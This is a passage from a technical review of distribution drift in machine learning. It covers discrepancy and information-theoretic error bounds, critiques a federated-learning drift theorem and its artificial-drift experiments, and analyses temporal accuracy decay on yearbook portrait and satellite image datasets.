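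The last column gives the weakest limits in this example because the classes overlap. Even without drift, λ includes the unavoidable 15.9% error twice, once for each period, and the old error adds it a third time. The labelled discrepancy gives much closer limits, but an operator with enough labels to estimate it could measure the new error directly. The labelled discrepancy is more useful for choosing a training method, since it covers every model in the class before anyone has trained one. Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023) use it this way in *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems* and prove that the discrepancy term in a learning guarantee for drifting data can't be improved in general.

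### Moving along the boundary or turning it

We can add a second feature, independent of the class and also with standard deviation 1, and shift only that feature. The classifier doesn't use this feature, so the data moves parallel to the boundary and the error stays at 15.9% however large the shift is. The distances still grow as before. At a shift of 3, TV is 0.866 and KL is 4.5, as in the bottom row of the table.

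The unlabelled discrepancy gives the right answer only if H suits the deployed model. The discrepancy is zero if H contains only thresholds on the first feature, but at least 0.866 if H contains straight boundaries in every direction, because some of those models use the second feature. Hinder and colleagues note the same problem for kernel classifiers, for which the discrepancy is a maximum mean discrepancy and can be large even when the drift does not affect the decision boundary.

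In the third example, the labelling rule changes but the input distribution stays the same. The inputs are spread evenly in all directions around a centre point, and a straight line through this point separates the two labels. The line then rotates by 18 degrees. A model that had learned the old line perfectly is now wrong in two opposite wedges of 18 degrees each, which contain 36/360 = 10% of the inputs. This error occurs even though every distance between the training and deployment input distributions is zero.

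For straight lines through the centre, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues equals the actual error. The discrepancy is zero, and λ is 10% because any line between the old and new rules splits those 10 points of error between the two periods. The joint TV, also 0.1, gives the same limit. The KL divergence is infinite, as in the threshold example, but becomes finite if labels are noisy. If 5% of labels are flipped at random in both periods, KL is about 0.27. The model's error then rises from 5% to 14%, while the KL limit is about 41%.

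Here error rises linearly with the angle, by one percentage point for every 1.8 degrees. In theory, then, a plot of error against distance can be S-shaped, flat or straight, depending on what changes and which distance measure is used.

### The same distance with very different errors

An upper bound doesn't prove that error must rise. The two overlapping classes can change in several ways that all have a joint TV of 0.683 and a joint KL of 2:

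| Change | Error of the old classifier |
|---|---|
| Both classes move apart, to −3 and +3 | 0.1% |
| Both shift by 2 parallel to the boundary | 15.9% |
| Both shift upwards by 2 | 42.1% |
| The two classes swap places | 84.1% |

All four drifts start from an error of 15.9%. The first makes the task easier, so the error falls almost to zero. The last raises the error exactly to the TV limit, even though the overall distribution of inputs does not change. An operator who knows only the joint distance can't tell which of these results to expect.

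Experiments usually avoid this ambiguity by moving the data further and further in one direction. If that direction is harmful, error will rise with distance over much of the range. The resulting error curve shows how the model responds to that change, but a different change of the same size may reduce error. Hinder and colleagues criticise worst-case bounds on similar grounds, arguing that the harm these bounds allow for is possible but unlikely in practice, which makes the bounds very loose on average.

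### Measures that take the model into account

One way to tighten these bounds is to use the model that is actually in service. The ordinary discrepancy searches over all pairs of models in H. Stavropoulos describes a version from earlier work that fixes one of the two as the deployed model h and searches only over the other:

disc(h) = max over f in H of (disagreement of h and f on new inputs − their disagreement on old inputs).

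This can replace disc in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, because their proof only compares h with one other model. In the example where both classes shift upwards, it lowers the discrepancy from 0.69 to 0.49 at a shift of 3, but only from 0.242 to 0.239 at a shift of 1.

Stavropoulos then removes another source of slack with a quantity called the shift multiaccuracy error:

SMAE(h) = max over f in H of (disagreement of h and f on new inputs − old error of f).

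The bound becomes

new error of h ≤ SMAE(h) + λ.

Let f again be the model that attains λ. On new data, the error rate of h is at most the rate at which h and f disagree plus the error rate of f. By the definition of SMAE, that disagreement rate is at most SMAE(h) plus the error rate of f on old data. The error rates of f on old and new data add up to λ, so the error rate of h on new data is at most SMAE(h) + λ. This bound has no separate term for the error rate of h on old data.

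In the example with δ = 1, the maximum comes from the model that always predicts "negative". It disagrees with the deployed classifier on the 73.9% of new inputs above 0, and its error on the old data was 50%, so the SMAE is the difference, 23.9%. Adding λ (37.5%) gives a limit of 61.4%, compared with 77.6% for the older bound. The actual error is 26.1%, so most of the older bound's excess remains.

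An operator can estimate the SMAE from old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs, and can train a model to keep it small, but neither helps with λ. Stavropoulos also warns against the common remedy of reweighting old examples until their inputs resemble the new ones. Reweighting can reduce the discrepancy while increasing λ by any amount, and the operator would not see the increase. Finding the model f that attains the maximum can also take an impractical amount of time, even for simple model classes.

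### The theorem of Peng and colleagues for one client

Peng and colleagues bound the generalization gap, which includes the effects of both overfitting and drift. Their proof extends a single-learner result from *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2020). It is easiest to follow with one client that trains on N examples from the old distribution P and then makes predictions on data from the new distribution Q.

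The proof compares two situations. In the first, the model meets an example from its own training set. In the second, it meets an independent example from Q. The KL divergence between them is exactly

I(w; Z) + KL(P‖Q),

where w is the trained model and Z one training example. The first term is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the model reveals about that example. It is zero if the two are independent. The second term is the drift.

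A general inequality turns this divergence into a limit on the difference in average loss, provided that extreme losses are rare. Peng and colleagues assume in their case studies that the loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter r, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation r. For any positive number s, the inequality gives

expected gap ≤ (I(w; Z) + KL(P‖Q)) / s + s r²/2,

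and the best choice of s leads to

expected gap ≤ √(2r² (I(w; Z) + KL(P‖Q))),

averaged over the training examples.

More data usually shrinks the mutual information. For a model that is the average of n numbers drawn from a Gaussian, the mutual information is ½ log(n/(n − 1)), which is about 0.005 for 100 numbers and 0.00005 for 10,000. The KL term stays the same however much old data the client collects.

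With ample data, the bound is close to r√(2KL). For a Gaussian whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, this is rδ, which grows linearly with the shift. Any loss between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with r = ½, so the bound limits the increase to δ/2, which matches the √(KL/2) column of the table. For classification error, the drift part of the theorem is therefore no tighter than Pinsker's inequality.

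The theorem uses the divergence of the old data from the new. For the faulty sensor, whose readings shrink to the range from 0 to 50, this divergence is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit on the error, even though a model that was right everywhere is still right. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2022) extends the earlier analysis to other measures, including the Wasserstein distance, which stays finite in cases like this. But bounds of that kind usually require a loss that changes smoothly with the data, and classification error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary.

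The full theorem follows their timetable, in which a model trained on A and B serves first B and then C. Training gives weight α to B, and the two stages take up shares τ₁ and τ₂ of the slot. With ample data and one client, the bound is the average, over all sequences of A, B and C, of

r√2 × [τ₁(1 − α)√KL(A‖B) + τ₂α√KL(B‖C) + τ₂(1 − α)√KL(A‖C)].

The first term appears because some of the training data is already out of date when the model enters service. The other two compare the new distribution with each part of the training data. (Peng and colleagues omit the √2 when they print this formula, which changes the height of the bound but not its shape.)

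They draw two conclusions that go further than the theorem. The first is that the gap itself grows more slowly as KL increases, because the square root flattens. The theorem implies this only for the bound, and in the Gaussian example even the bound rises steadily with the size of the shift. The second is that the observed rise in test error with distance verifies the theorem. A flat or falling curve would also have satisfied it. Only a gap larger than the bound could contradict the theorem, so a real test has to compare the size of the gap with the bound.

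### Why more clients do not reduce the error from drift

For K clients, the theorem's bound is the sum of the clients' individual bounds divided by K². If the clients are identical, this equals the one-client bound divided by K. With 100 identical clients, drift could therefore cause at most a hundredth of the error that the bound allows with one.

This can't be right for the drift term. Suppose all clients draw plenty of data from the same distribution. They learn almost the same model, so averaging on the server barely changes it, whether there are two clients or two hundred. When the data changes, the averaged model's loss rises by the same amount in either case.

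The factor comes from Barnes, Dytso and Poor (2022), in *Improved Information Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Distributed and Federated Learning*, where it is correct. They measure overfitting by replacing one training example with a fresh one and observing how much the loss changes. The replacement alters one client's model, and averaging over K clients reduces the effect by a factor of K. Their proof assumes that the fresh example comes from the same distribution as the training data. Drift breaks this assumption, and averaging can't reduce its effect because it affects every client at once.

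Peng and colleagues first bound each training example's contribution to the gap, including the KL term. Averaging these contributions over the clients would give a valid bound without the extra 1/K. They then cite Barnes and colleagues' theorem and apply the 1/K factor to the whole expression.

A small calculation shows that the theorem fails as stated. It uses squared error, which belongs to the family of losses that both proofs assume (the Bregman divergences). Each client estimates a mean by averaging n readings, and the server averages the K estimates. The readings have standard deviation 1, and their mean changes by δ after training. The expected gap on the new data is

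δ² + 2/(nK).

The first part comes from drift and does not depend on K. The second part is the overfitting that Barnes and colleagues calculate for this example, and it shrinks with more clients.

Let the mean alternate between 0 and 1, with each new model trained only on the latest readings. With ample data, the gap after every change is 1. In this example, the condition on extreme losses holds with r² = 6, so the one-client bound is √6, or about 2.45, which is safely above 1. For ten clients, the theorem lowers it to 0.245, but the gap is still 1. The theorem already fails with three clients. (Each stage's share of the slot makes no difference, because the average gap and the bound are both proportional to τ₂.)

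The factor also fails for classification error, which the proof does not cover but Peng and colleagues measure in their experiments. When the two Gaussian classes shift upwards by 1, the error rises by 10.3 percentage points. The one-client bound allows a rise of 50 points, and dividing it by ten would allow only 5.

A sound version would apply 1/K to the overfitting term and leave the drift term the same as for one client. Adding clients could then still help if each has little data. It might also help by adding more varied examples, but showing this would need a different argument, because the theorem assumes all clients share one underlying distribution.

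Several of the paper's conclusions about adding clients depend on the disputed factor:

- Peng and colleagues recommend adding clients to improve performance under drift, because all their bounds fall as K rises.
- They report that a system with more clients can reach a given level of error on a smaller budget. They calculated these cost curves from the bound and did not measure them.
- They rank the benefit of extra clients as greatest under random drift, then periodic, then gradual. Dividing several bounds by the same K lowers the largest one most, so this ranking also follows from the factor.

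Below a certain transition probability, their bound is highest for random drift and lowest for gradual drift. They also claim that this threshold falls as K rises, which is wrong even if the factor is correct, because K divides all three bounds equally and so can't change where the bounds cross.

The factor does not affect conclusions that hold K fixed. The bound still rises with KL and still falls when retraining takes up less of the slot. These criticisms concern the theorem in the 2025 preprint. The journal version by Peng and colleagues appeared in 2026 (volume 13, pages 3409 to 3425). Anyone who wants to use the bound to choose the number of clients should first check whether the published theorem still divides the KL term by K.

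## Plotting error against distance with artificial drift

Researchers who create drift themselves can choose how far the data moves and measure the error at each distance. This is seldom possible with natural data, which usually changes in several ways at once. Peng and colleagues created three kinds of artificial drift for the figure that supports their claim that average test error rises with distance.

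### Circles, digits and photographs

In Peng and colleagues' simplest data set, CIRCLE, points inside a circle belong to one class and points outside it to another, so moving the circle's centre changes the labelling rule. They also rotated the handwritten digits of MNIST and divided the photographs of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of animal and vehicle, into groups with different class mixes. They drew these mixes from a Dirichlet distribution and used the reciprocal of its concentration parameter, 1/α, as the distance.

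For the circles and digits, the clients were Raspberry Pi computers, the server was a laptop, and the model was a two-layer convolutional network. The photographs required a larger network, ResNet18, which ran on a machine with a graphics processor. Each run lasted 20 time slots, and the clients held unequal data. After every slot, the model's errors on the current distribution and the next one counted equally towards the average.

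The results appear only as curves, without a table of values, but the axis labels indicate their rough size:

| Data | What changes | Horizontal axis | Labels on the error axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCLE | Labelling rule | Distance between centres, 0.025 to 0.125 | 4% to 16% |
| MNIST | Mainly the inputs | Rotation by 90 or 180 degrees | 14% to 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Class frequencies | 1/α, from 0.1 to 100 | 25% to 55% |

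Peng and colleagues report that the error grows with distance in all three panels. They don't mention repeated runs or error bars in the text or the caption. For this figure, they also don't give the number of distributions in the ring or the probability of moving between them.

Chance could matter in runs this short. Suppose the data has a 50% probability of staying where it is in each slot. A run of 20 slots then contains 10 changes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If each change adds 20 percentage points to the error on the next distribution, variation in the number of changes alone gives the average error a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. This noise would cancel if every distance used the same sequence of moves, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.

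### What the average leaves out

Averaging in the error on familiar data makes the effect of drift look smaller. In the earlier example with errors of 10% and 30%, drift adds 20 points, but the average is only 10 points above the familiar error. If half of the slots bring no change, the average is 5 points above it.

The training schedule reduces the measured effect further. Each new model starts from the previous one and trains on both the current and the previous distribution. With only four possible rotations, the next one is often an angle the network has already learned. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), networks trained only on upright MNIST digits lost about 55 points of accuracy on rotated ones and misclassified roughly 60% of them. The networks and angles differ, but an average error near 20% clearly doesn't describe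 how rotation affects a model trained only on upright digits.

Part of the rise in error may even come from the familiar data. When the circle moves, points between the old and new boundaries have different labels in the previous and current distributions. A model trained on both distributions can't fit both labels for these points, and the region they occupy grows with the distance. Plotting a separate curve for each stage of the slot would show how much of the increase this conflict causes.

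### The circle panel

Of the three horizontal axes, the distance between centres is the closest to a real drift distance. Suppose the points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and the circle has a radius of 0.3. If the centre moves by d, the points in two crescents with a combined area of about 4 × 0.3 × d change label. A model that had learned the old circle exactly would be wrong on about 3% of points at d = 0.025 and about 15% at d = 0.125. The geometry makes the error rise almost in a straight line, so the panel is more a check of the set-up than a test of a theory.

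### The digit panel

The digit panel marks only two angles, which can show a rise but not the shape of a curve. Rotation is also circular. A turn of 270 degrees is a turn of 90 degrees the other way, so digits rotated by 90 and 270 degrees have the same total variation distance from upright digits. The distances in Peng and colleagues' theoretical Gaussian example therefore don't apply to rotated digits. In that example, the mean moves by an equal step from each distribution to the next, so the fourth is three steps from the first, and the KL divergence between them is nine times that between neighbours.

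If the angle in the figure is the step between neighbouring distributions in the ring, a step of 180 degrees gives only two distributions, upright and upside down. Training on the latest two distributions may then cover every distribution that can come next.

Turning a digit upside down also changes the labelling rule for some images, because a 6 becomes a shape that people would call a 9. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) left the 9s out of rotated MNIST for this reason. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of the digits, so they could substantially affect the error at 180 degrees.

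### The photograph panel

The CIFAR-10 drift is mainly label shift. *FedDAA* (Peng and Tang, 2025) lists label shift, changes in the inputs and changes in the labelling rule as three separate sources of drift. In the distance figure, a single claim covers all three.

The 1/α axis also stretches the largest distances. If each class mix is drawn independently with the same α for all ten classes, the average total variation between two mixes is 0.17 at 1/α = 0.1, 0.47 at 1, 0.83 at 10 and 0.90 at 100. The last tenfold increase in 1/α adds only 0.07 to the average distance, so if the error flattened there, the choice of axis could be the cause.

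A larger problem is that changing 1/α alters the training data as well as the later data. Under pure label shift, a frozen model's overall error is the average of its per-class error rates, weighted by how common each class is. If these rates range from 5% to 25%, no change in the class mix can push the overall error above 25%, and some changes reduce it.

But at 1/α = 100, nearly all the images in a typical distribution belong to one class. A model trained on two such distributions has seen few examples of the other classes and will probably get most of them wrong. At the same time, familiar data becomes very easy, because always guessing the commonest class is nearly always right. In the extreme case, the error is close to 0% before a change and close to 100% after it, which averages to 50%. The rise in this panel may therefore come largely from what the model failed to learn. (The clients'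 unequal data also came from a Dirichlet distribution, and the paper does not say whether that imbalance stayed fixed as 1/α rose.)

A cleaner test of label shift would keep the training mix balanced and vary only the test mix. Another option would be to change the photographs. Peng and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images when they compared training algorithms, but not in the distance experiment.

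### Why the drift patterns separate

The second claim, that differences between drift patterns widen with distance, is partly true by construction. At distance zero, all the distributions in the ring are identical, so periodic, gradual and random drift are the same experiment. Any difference in error between them at a larger distance must have grown from zero.

Suppose the error rises by 2 points per unit of distance under one pattern and by 3 under another. The difference grows from 1 point at a distance of 1 to 5 points at a distance of 5, even though the second pattern adds 1.5 times as much error at every distance. A change in this ratio with distance would be more informative, but calculating the ratio requires the error at distance zero, and the smallest settings in the three panels are 0.025, 90 degrees and 0.1.

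### Frozen networks on rotated images

A simpler design trains a network on upright images and then tests it, without further training, at one angle after another. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) reports such tests for small vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and need a positional encoding to keep track of where each patch was. One version learned a separate code for each position, and the other derived its codes from similarities between patches. Converted from accuracy to error, the results for ten synthetic digits and four simple shapes were:

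| Error (%) | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, learned encoding | 33.7 | 65.6 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| Digits, similarity encoding | 13.8 | 43.1 | 68.5 | 80.5 | 84.9 | 81.3 |
| Shapes, learned encoding | 23.3 | 27.8 | 30.3 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| Shapes, similarity encoding | 2.8 | 19.0 | 36.5 | 47.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The same rotation raises error by very different amounts depending on the data and the network. On digits, most of the increase comes before 45 degrees, and then the curves flatten. The network with learned encoding reached 97% error on digits, worse than the 90% expected from random guessing. On shapes, the similarity encoding is far better at 15 degrees but worse at 45, so a test at a single angle could make either network look better.

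With the similarity encoding, the error on digits fell slightly between 75 and 90 degrees. The paper attributes this to the symmetry of some digits, but the symmetry it mentions applies to a turn of 180 degrees. The drop may also be noise, as the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. The tests do not include upright images, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 23.3% error on shapes at 15 degrees comes from rotation and how much was there before.

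Error need not keep rising up to 180 degrees. A 0, a 1 or an 8 looks much the same upside down, so a network trained only on upright digits may recognise these more easily at 180 degrees than at 90. For such digits, a larger angle does not necessarily mean a greater distance from the training data, which makes the digit panel harder to interpret between 90 and 180 degrees.

### Lower error after a larger drift

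When a model keeps learning, its error also depends on how much time has passed since the drift. In the artificial streams of Webb and colleagues, several tree-based algorithms ended with lower error after larger shifts in the inputs, but Naive Bayes, which treats the attributes as independent within each class, never returned to the error it would have had without drift.

Webb and colleagues did a longer run on 1,000 streams to investigate the surprising result for trees. They used the basic Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive. Each stream was paired with another that had the same first 100,000 examples. After those examples, the input distribution stayed the same in one stream of the pair and jumped by a distance of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the other.

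The drift raised the error at first. But starting 56,000 examples after the drift, the tree on the drifted stream had the lower error more often than the tree on the stable stream. After a million examples, the drifted stream had the lower error in 126 pairs and the stable stream in 75, and the rest were tied. The average difference was small, but chance is an unlikely explanation (one-tailed sign test, p = 0.0001).

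Their explanation is that a Hoeffding tree splits a branch only after enough examples show that the split helps, so it learned some rare combinations of attributes only once the shift had made them common. It also kept what it had learned about combinations that had since become rare, so the drift in effect gave it a more varied training set.

The experiment doesn't include a tree trained only on the later distribution, which would have shown whether that distribution was easier to learn. The 0.7 also may not be comparable with Hellinger distances elsewhere, because the formula that Webb and colleagues print for the distance between inputs omits the square roots used to define the Hellinger distance.

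### A cleaner experiment

A controlled test should separate the immediate damage from later learning, and a harder task from an outdated model. The following steps do this:

1. Choose several directions of change, including some that might be harmless. For digits, these could be rotation, thicker strokes and a different class mix. Measure the distance from the original data with the same measure in every direction.
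2. Train on the original data only, then freeze the model. Choose all the training settings without looking at results on changed data.
3. Test the model at every distance, including zero, on altered copies of the same held-out examples. Check that the alteration has no side effects. For example, turning a square image by 45 degrees leaves empty corners, so *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* applies a circular mask to all images.
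4. Repeat the training with several random seeds. Subtract each model's error at distance zero from its errors at the other distances, then report the mean and spread of the differences.
5. Train another model on the changed data, with the same number of examples, and test it on new examples of that data. The difference between its error and the frozen model's error shows how much retraining could help.
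6. Report the error after the change separately from the error on familiar data. An operator who needs an average can then weight the two by the time spent in each stage.

The table illustrates the results with the two Gaussian classes from the earlier examples, whose means start at −1 and +1. In each row, both classes move by the same amount, so the joint total variation is 0.197 for every shift of 0.5 and 0.383 for every shift of 1. Errors are percentages, and the rises are calculated from unrounded values.

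| Shift | Direction | Frozen model | Rise from zero | Model trained on changed data | Error that retraining removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 15.9 | 0 | 15.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Both upwards | 18.8 | 2.9 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | Parallel to the boundary | 15.9 | 0 | 15.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Towards each other | 30.9 | 15.0 | 30.9 | 0 |
| 1 | Both upwards | 26.1 | 10.3 | 15.9 | 10.3 |
| 1 | Parallel to the boundary | 15.9 | 0 | 15.9 | 0 |
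| 1 | Towards each other | 50.0 | 34.1 | 50.0 | 0 |

Error rises most when the classes move towards each other, because they overlap more than before. Retraining would not help, since the old threshold is still the best one. A plot of only the frozen model's error would make this look like the most urgent case for an update.

These values describe an ideal classifier, but a real one varies with its training sample. Suppose each seed draws 50 examples per class and places the threshold halfway between the two class averages. The threshold then has a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the error is about 0.2 percentage points on the original data and 1.7 points after both classes shift upwards by 1. Models that look equally good on the old test set can therefore get worse by different amounts. Even with five seeds, the mean error at a shift of 1 would have a standard error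 of about 0.8 points.

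## Measuring decay on images collected over many years

Researchers can't choose how far natural images drift, so they study real decay by training a model on images up to a certain date and testing it on images from later years. For their main results in 2022, Yao and colleagues used one cutoff date per data set. Their standard network correctly classified 97.99% of unseen yearbook portraits from before 1970, but 79.50% of later ones and 63.09% of those from the worst year.

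Accuracy fell much less on FMoW-Time, a set of satellite images showing 62 types of land use. It was 58.07% on images from 2002 to 2015 and 54.07% on images from 2016 and 2017. In the worse of the two later years, accuracy was 46.00%. If 54.07% is the average of just those two years, as Yao and colleagues describe, accuracy in the other year was about 62%, higher than in the training period.

A single cutoff can't show whether the result depends on the date chosen. On the yearbook portraits it does, to a surprising degree.

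### Reading a time matrix

A time matrix repeats the experiment for every possible cutoff. Each row is a model trained on all data up to the end of one period, and each column is a period it is tested on. Here is an invented example for a portrait classifier, with accuracy in per cent:

| Trained through | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 96 | 84 | 72 | 78 |
| 1970s | 95 | 90 | 79 | 82 |
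| 1980s | 94 | 89 | 84 | 85 |
| 1990s | 94 | 89 | 85 | 92 |

The diagonal (96, 90, 84, 92) gives each model's accuracy on unseen portraits from the last decade in its training data. Entries to the right of the diagonal are accuracies on later decades, and entries to the left are accuracies on earlier decades, where a drop would indicate forgetting.

Holzinger and Colletti summarise such a matrix with three numbers. Current accuracy is the average of the diagonal, here 90.5%. Future accuracy is the average of all entries to the right of the diagonal, here 80%. Decay is the difference between the two, here 10.5 percentage points.

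For a single training cutoff, the same three numbers can differ considerably from the overall figures. The model trained through the 1960s loses 18 points, averaging 78% on later periods. The model trained through the 1980s gains a point, from 84% on the 1980s to 85% on the 1990s. Early cutoffs count for more in the overall figure because they have more future periods to average.

Measured decay also depends on the reference accuracy, so two papers can report different decay for the same model on the same images. Yao and colleagues compare future accuracy with the average over all the training years, instead of only the last one. For the model trained through the 1980s, that average is 89%, so the gain of one point becomes a loss of four.

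### Which networks lose most on the yearbook portraits

Holzinger and Colletti built a matrix of this kind from the yearbook portraits, with one row and one column for each of the 104 years that had enough of them. They trained on 70% of each year's portraits and tested on the other 30%, except for years after a model's cutoff, where they tested on all the portraits. They ran every experiment with five random seeds.

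Twelve of the models were networks trained from scratch, in four families of three sizes each. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) treats the image as a list of pixel values. A convolutional network (CNN) detects small local patterns anywhere in the image, and a residual network (ResNet) adds shortcuts between layers to make deeper versions easier to train. The fourth family is vision transformers (ViTs). Nine other models used a frozen encoder, which is a network that someone else has already trained on a large image collection. In these models, only a simple linear classifier on top of the encoder was trained on the portraits.

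The table below compares selected models. Current accuracy is future accuracy plus decay. The last column divides the decay by the amount by which current accuracy exceeds 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

| Model | Current accuracy (%) | Future accuracy (%) | Decay (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-L (large) | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| CNN-M (medium) | 92.3 | 78.4 | 13.9 | 33% |
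| ResNet-L | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| MLP-S (small) | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP-B32, frozen | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 39% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

(The text of the paper calls 62.3% the starting accuracy of MLP-S. It is the future accuracy, as the paper's own table shows, and the model starts at about 69.4%.)

Holzinger and Colletti's conclusion that the models with the highest current accuracy are the least robust depends on measuring decay in percentage points. By that measure, the CNNs and ResNets lose 12.3 to 13.9 points, the frozen encoders 7.9 to 10.4, and MLP-S only 7.1. But a model that starts at 69% accuracy can lose only 19 points before it is guessing. As a share of accuracy above chance, MLP-S loses slightly more than the large CNN, and DINOv3-S, the frozen encoder that loses the fewest points, loses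 half.

Future accuracy matters more than either measure of decay when choosing a model. All three CNNs have higher average accuracy on future portraits (74.7% to 79.0%) than any of the frozen encoders (57.9% to 70.6%).

Holzinger and Colletti's explanation is that convolutional networks pick out small, telling details that date quickly. They support it with maps of the pixels that most influence each prediction. As they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the CNN's map tightened from a scatter over the cheeks and mouth to two bright spots at the eyes, while the MLP's stayed spread over the whole frame. This fits the explanation, but they did not change or hide the eyes to see whether the decay went away. The families also differ in capacity. The large CNN has 2.1 million trainable parameters, while the classifiers on the frozen encoders have between 770 and about 4,000.

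The two text data sets in the same study give mixed support. On Amazon reviews, recurrent networks (which read text word by word) fitted the training period best, and their error grew most. On scientific abstracts, the four model families trained on the data were almost equally accurate, and all lost about 3 points.

Changing the training method has done no better than changing the network. Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods, several of them designed for shifting data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. On the portraits, the best method reached 84.25% accuracy on later years, compared with 79.50% for ordinary training, but ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6.23 points between runs. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried to construct a future model from past ones by averaging their parameters, shrinking them or extending their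 trend. No approach consistently beat using the latest model. Weighting past years by their likely relevance did help in tests by Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, but that is a choice of retraining data rather than training method.

### Decay at different cutoffs

Holzinger and Colletti also report decay at four separate cutoffs. Averaged within each family, the losses in percentage points are as follows, with gains shown as negative numbers:

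| Family | 1905 | 1944 | 1978 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 8.3 | 16.7 | −5.3 | −6.4 |
| ResNet | 16.8 | 16.2 | −1.4 | −7.1 |
| MLP | −3.7 | 12.4 | −4.8 | −5.3 |
| ViT | 4.1 | 20.3 | −5.9 | −8.4 |
| Frozen encoders | 1.9 | 21.4 | −4.4 | −6.1 |

The 1905 column is mostly noise. Every model's accuracy for that year is a multiple of 10%, which is what five runs on just two test portraits would produce. The 2012 column is not much better, since its accuracies are all multiples of 1/190, which fits five runs on 38 portraits. With 38 portraits, a model with 90% accuracy would have a standard error of about 5 points. All 21 models were also tested on the same 38 portraits, so if these happened to be hard, every model family would seem to improve in 2013, the only future year.

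The middle columns are more reliable. With a cutoff of 1944, the frozen encoders' scores fell more than the CNNs', which reverses the overall ranking. The encoder from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, fell from 94.3% to 69.9%. The ranking probably reversed because the frozen encoders had by then learned the task well enough for their scores to have room to fall. CLIP's training data ran to 2020 and so probably included many photographs in later styles, but the score of the classifier built on it still fell.

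With a cutoff of 1978, 18 of the 21 models did better on later years than on 1978. CNN-L's accuracy was 85.9% on 1978 and 91.4% on later years. The latter figure is well above the 79.50% that Yao and colleagues found after 1970. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on eight more years of portraits removed much of the drop in accuracy.

These cutoffs change how to read the study's forgetting curves. Each curve plots a model's average accuracy against the years between the end of its training data and the test. The best networks start near 90% and lose accuracy fastest. The curves then converge and cross, and at the longest gaps they all flatten near 50%. From the curves, it looks as though any portrait classifier would become useless after enough decades.

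However, only models with early cutoffs can be tested at long gaps. A gap of 80 years requires a cutoff of 1933 or earlier, and the data set has only about 4,500 portraits from before 1930. Models trained through 1905 never rose above chance, so their accuracy could not decline as the gap grew. By contrast, the CNNs trained through 1944 averaged 80.3% accuracy over the following 69 years. The flat end of the curves therefore partly reflects a shortage of early training data. Plotting a separate curve for each cutoff would separate the effect of this shortage from the effect of the gap.

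The shortage also affects the overall averages. The first quarter of the cutoffs, which ends in the early 1930s, supplies 44% of the future entries in the matrix.

### Stale models and harder images

When accuracy is lower in a later year, the cause may be an outdated model or harder images. Retraining helps only with the first, as in the example of the two Gaussian classes. Comparing entries within a column of the time matrix separates the two causes, because the test images stay the same and only the age of the model changes.

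In the invented matrix, the model trained through the 1960s scores 72% on the 1980s and 78% on the 1990s, so it seems to recover. But a model trained through the decade in question would score 84% and 92%. The older model's shortfall grows from 12 points to 14. Averaging over all pairs of decades with the same gap gives:

| Gap in decades | Average accuracy (%) | Average shortfall from an up-to-date model (points) |
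|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 82.7 | 6 |
| 2 | 77.0 | 11 |
| 3 | 78.0 | 14 |

Accuracy alone suggests that decay stops after two decades, while the shortfall keeps growing.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, use a ratio instead of a difference. If A(t, u) is the accuracy of a model trained on period t and tested on period u, their transfer ratio is

g(t, u) = A(t, u) / A(u, u).

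The ratio of the old model's accuracy to that of a model trained on the test period equals 1 if the two are equally accurate. Over several future years, the ratio is the old model's average accuracy divided by the average accuracy of the up-to-date models on the same years.

Around 1970, one of the models for the yearbook portraits had an accuracy of 99% on the current year and 77% on the years that followed. Its accuracy on those later years was about 0.90 times that of up-to-date models, which must therefore have averaged about 77 / 0.90 = 85.6%. So about 13 of the 22 points lost came from the later portraits being harder, and would have been lost even if the model had been kept up to date. The other 9 or so came from the model's age.

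The old model was wrong on 23% of later portraits and the up-to-date models on 14.4%, so the old model made 1.6 times as many mistakes. Iovine and colleagues are therefore too generous in taking this case as evidence that it had largely kept up. When accuracy is high, a ratio of accuracies makes the effect of using an outdated model look small.

Chance also raises the ratio, especially when there are few classes. On a balanced task with two classes, random guessing would have a ratio of 0.53 against an up-to-date model with 95% accuracy. With 62 equally common classes, the ratio would be close to zero. The portraits' higher typical ratios (0.96 to 0.98, compared with about 0.75 for satellite images) therefore don't show that the portraits drift less.

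Another weakness is that an up-to-date model trained on a single year with few images can do worse than an older model with more data. Iovine and colleagues set the ratio to 1 in such cases, which hides the problem. The comparison would be fairer if both models had the same number of training images. Cumulative training, as in Holzinger and Colletti's matrix, creates the opposite problem, because the newer model always has more data, so the shortfall includes the benefit of the extra images.

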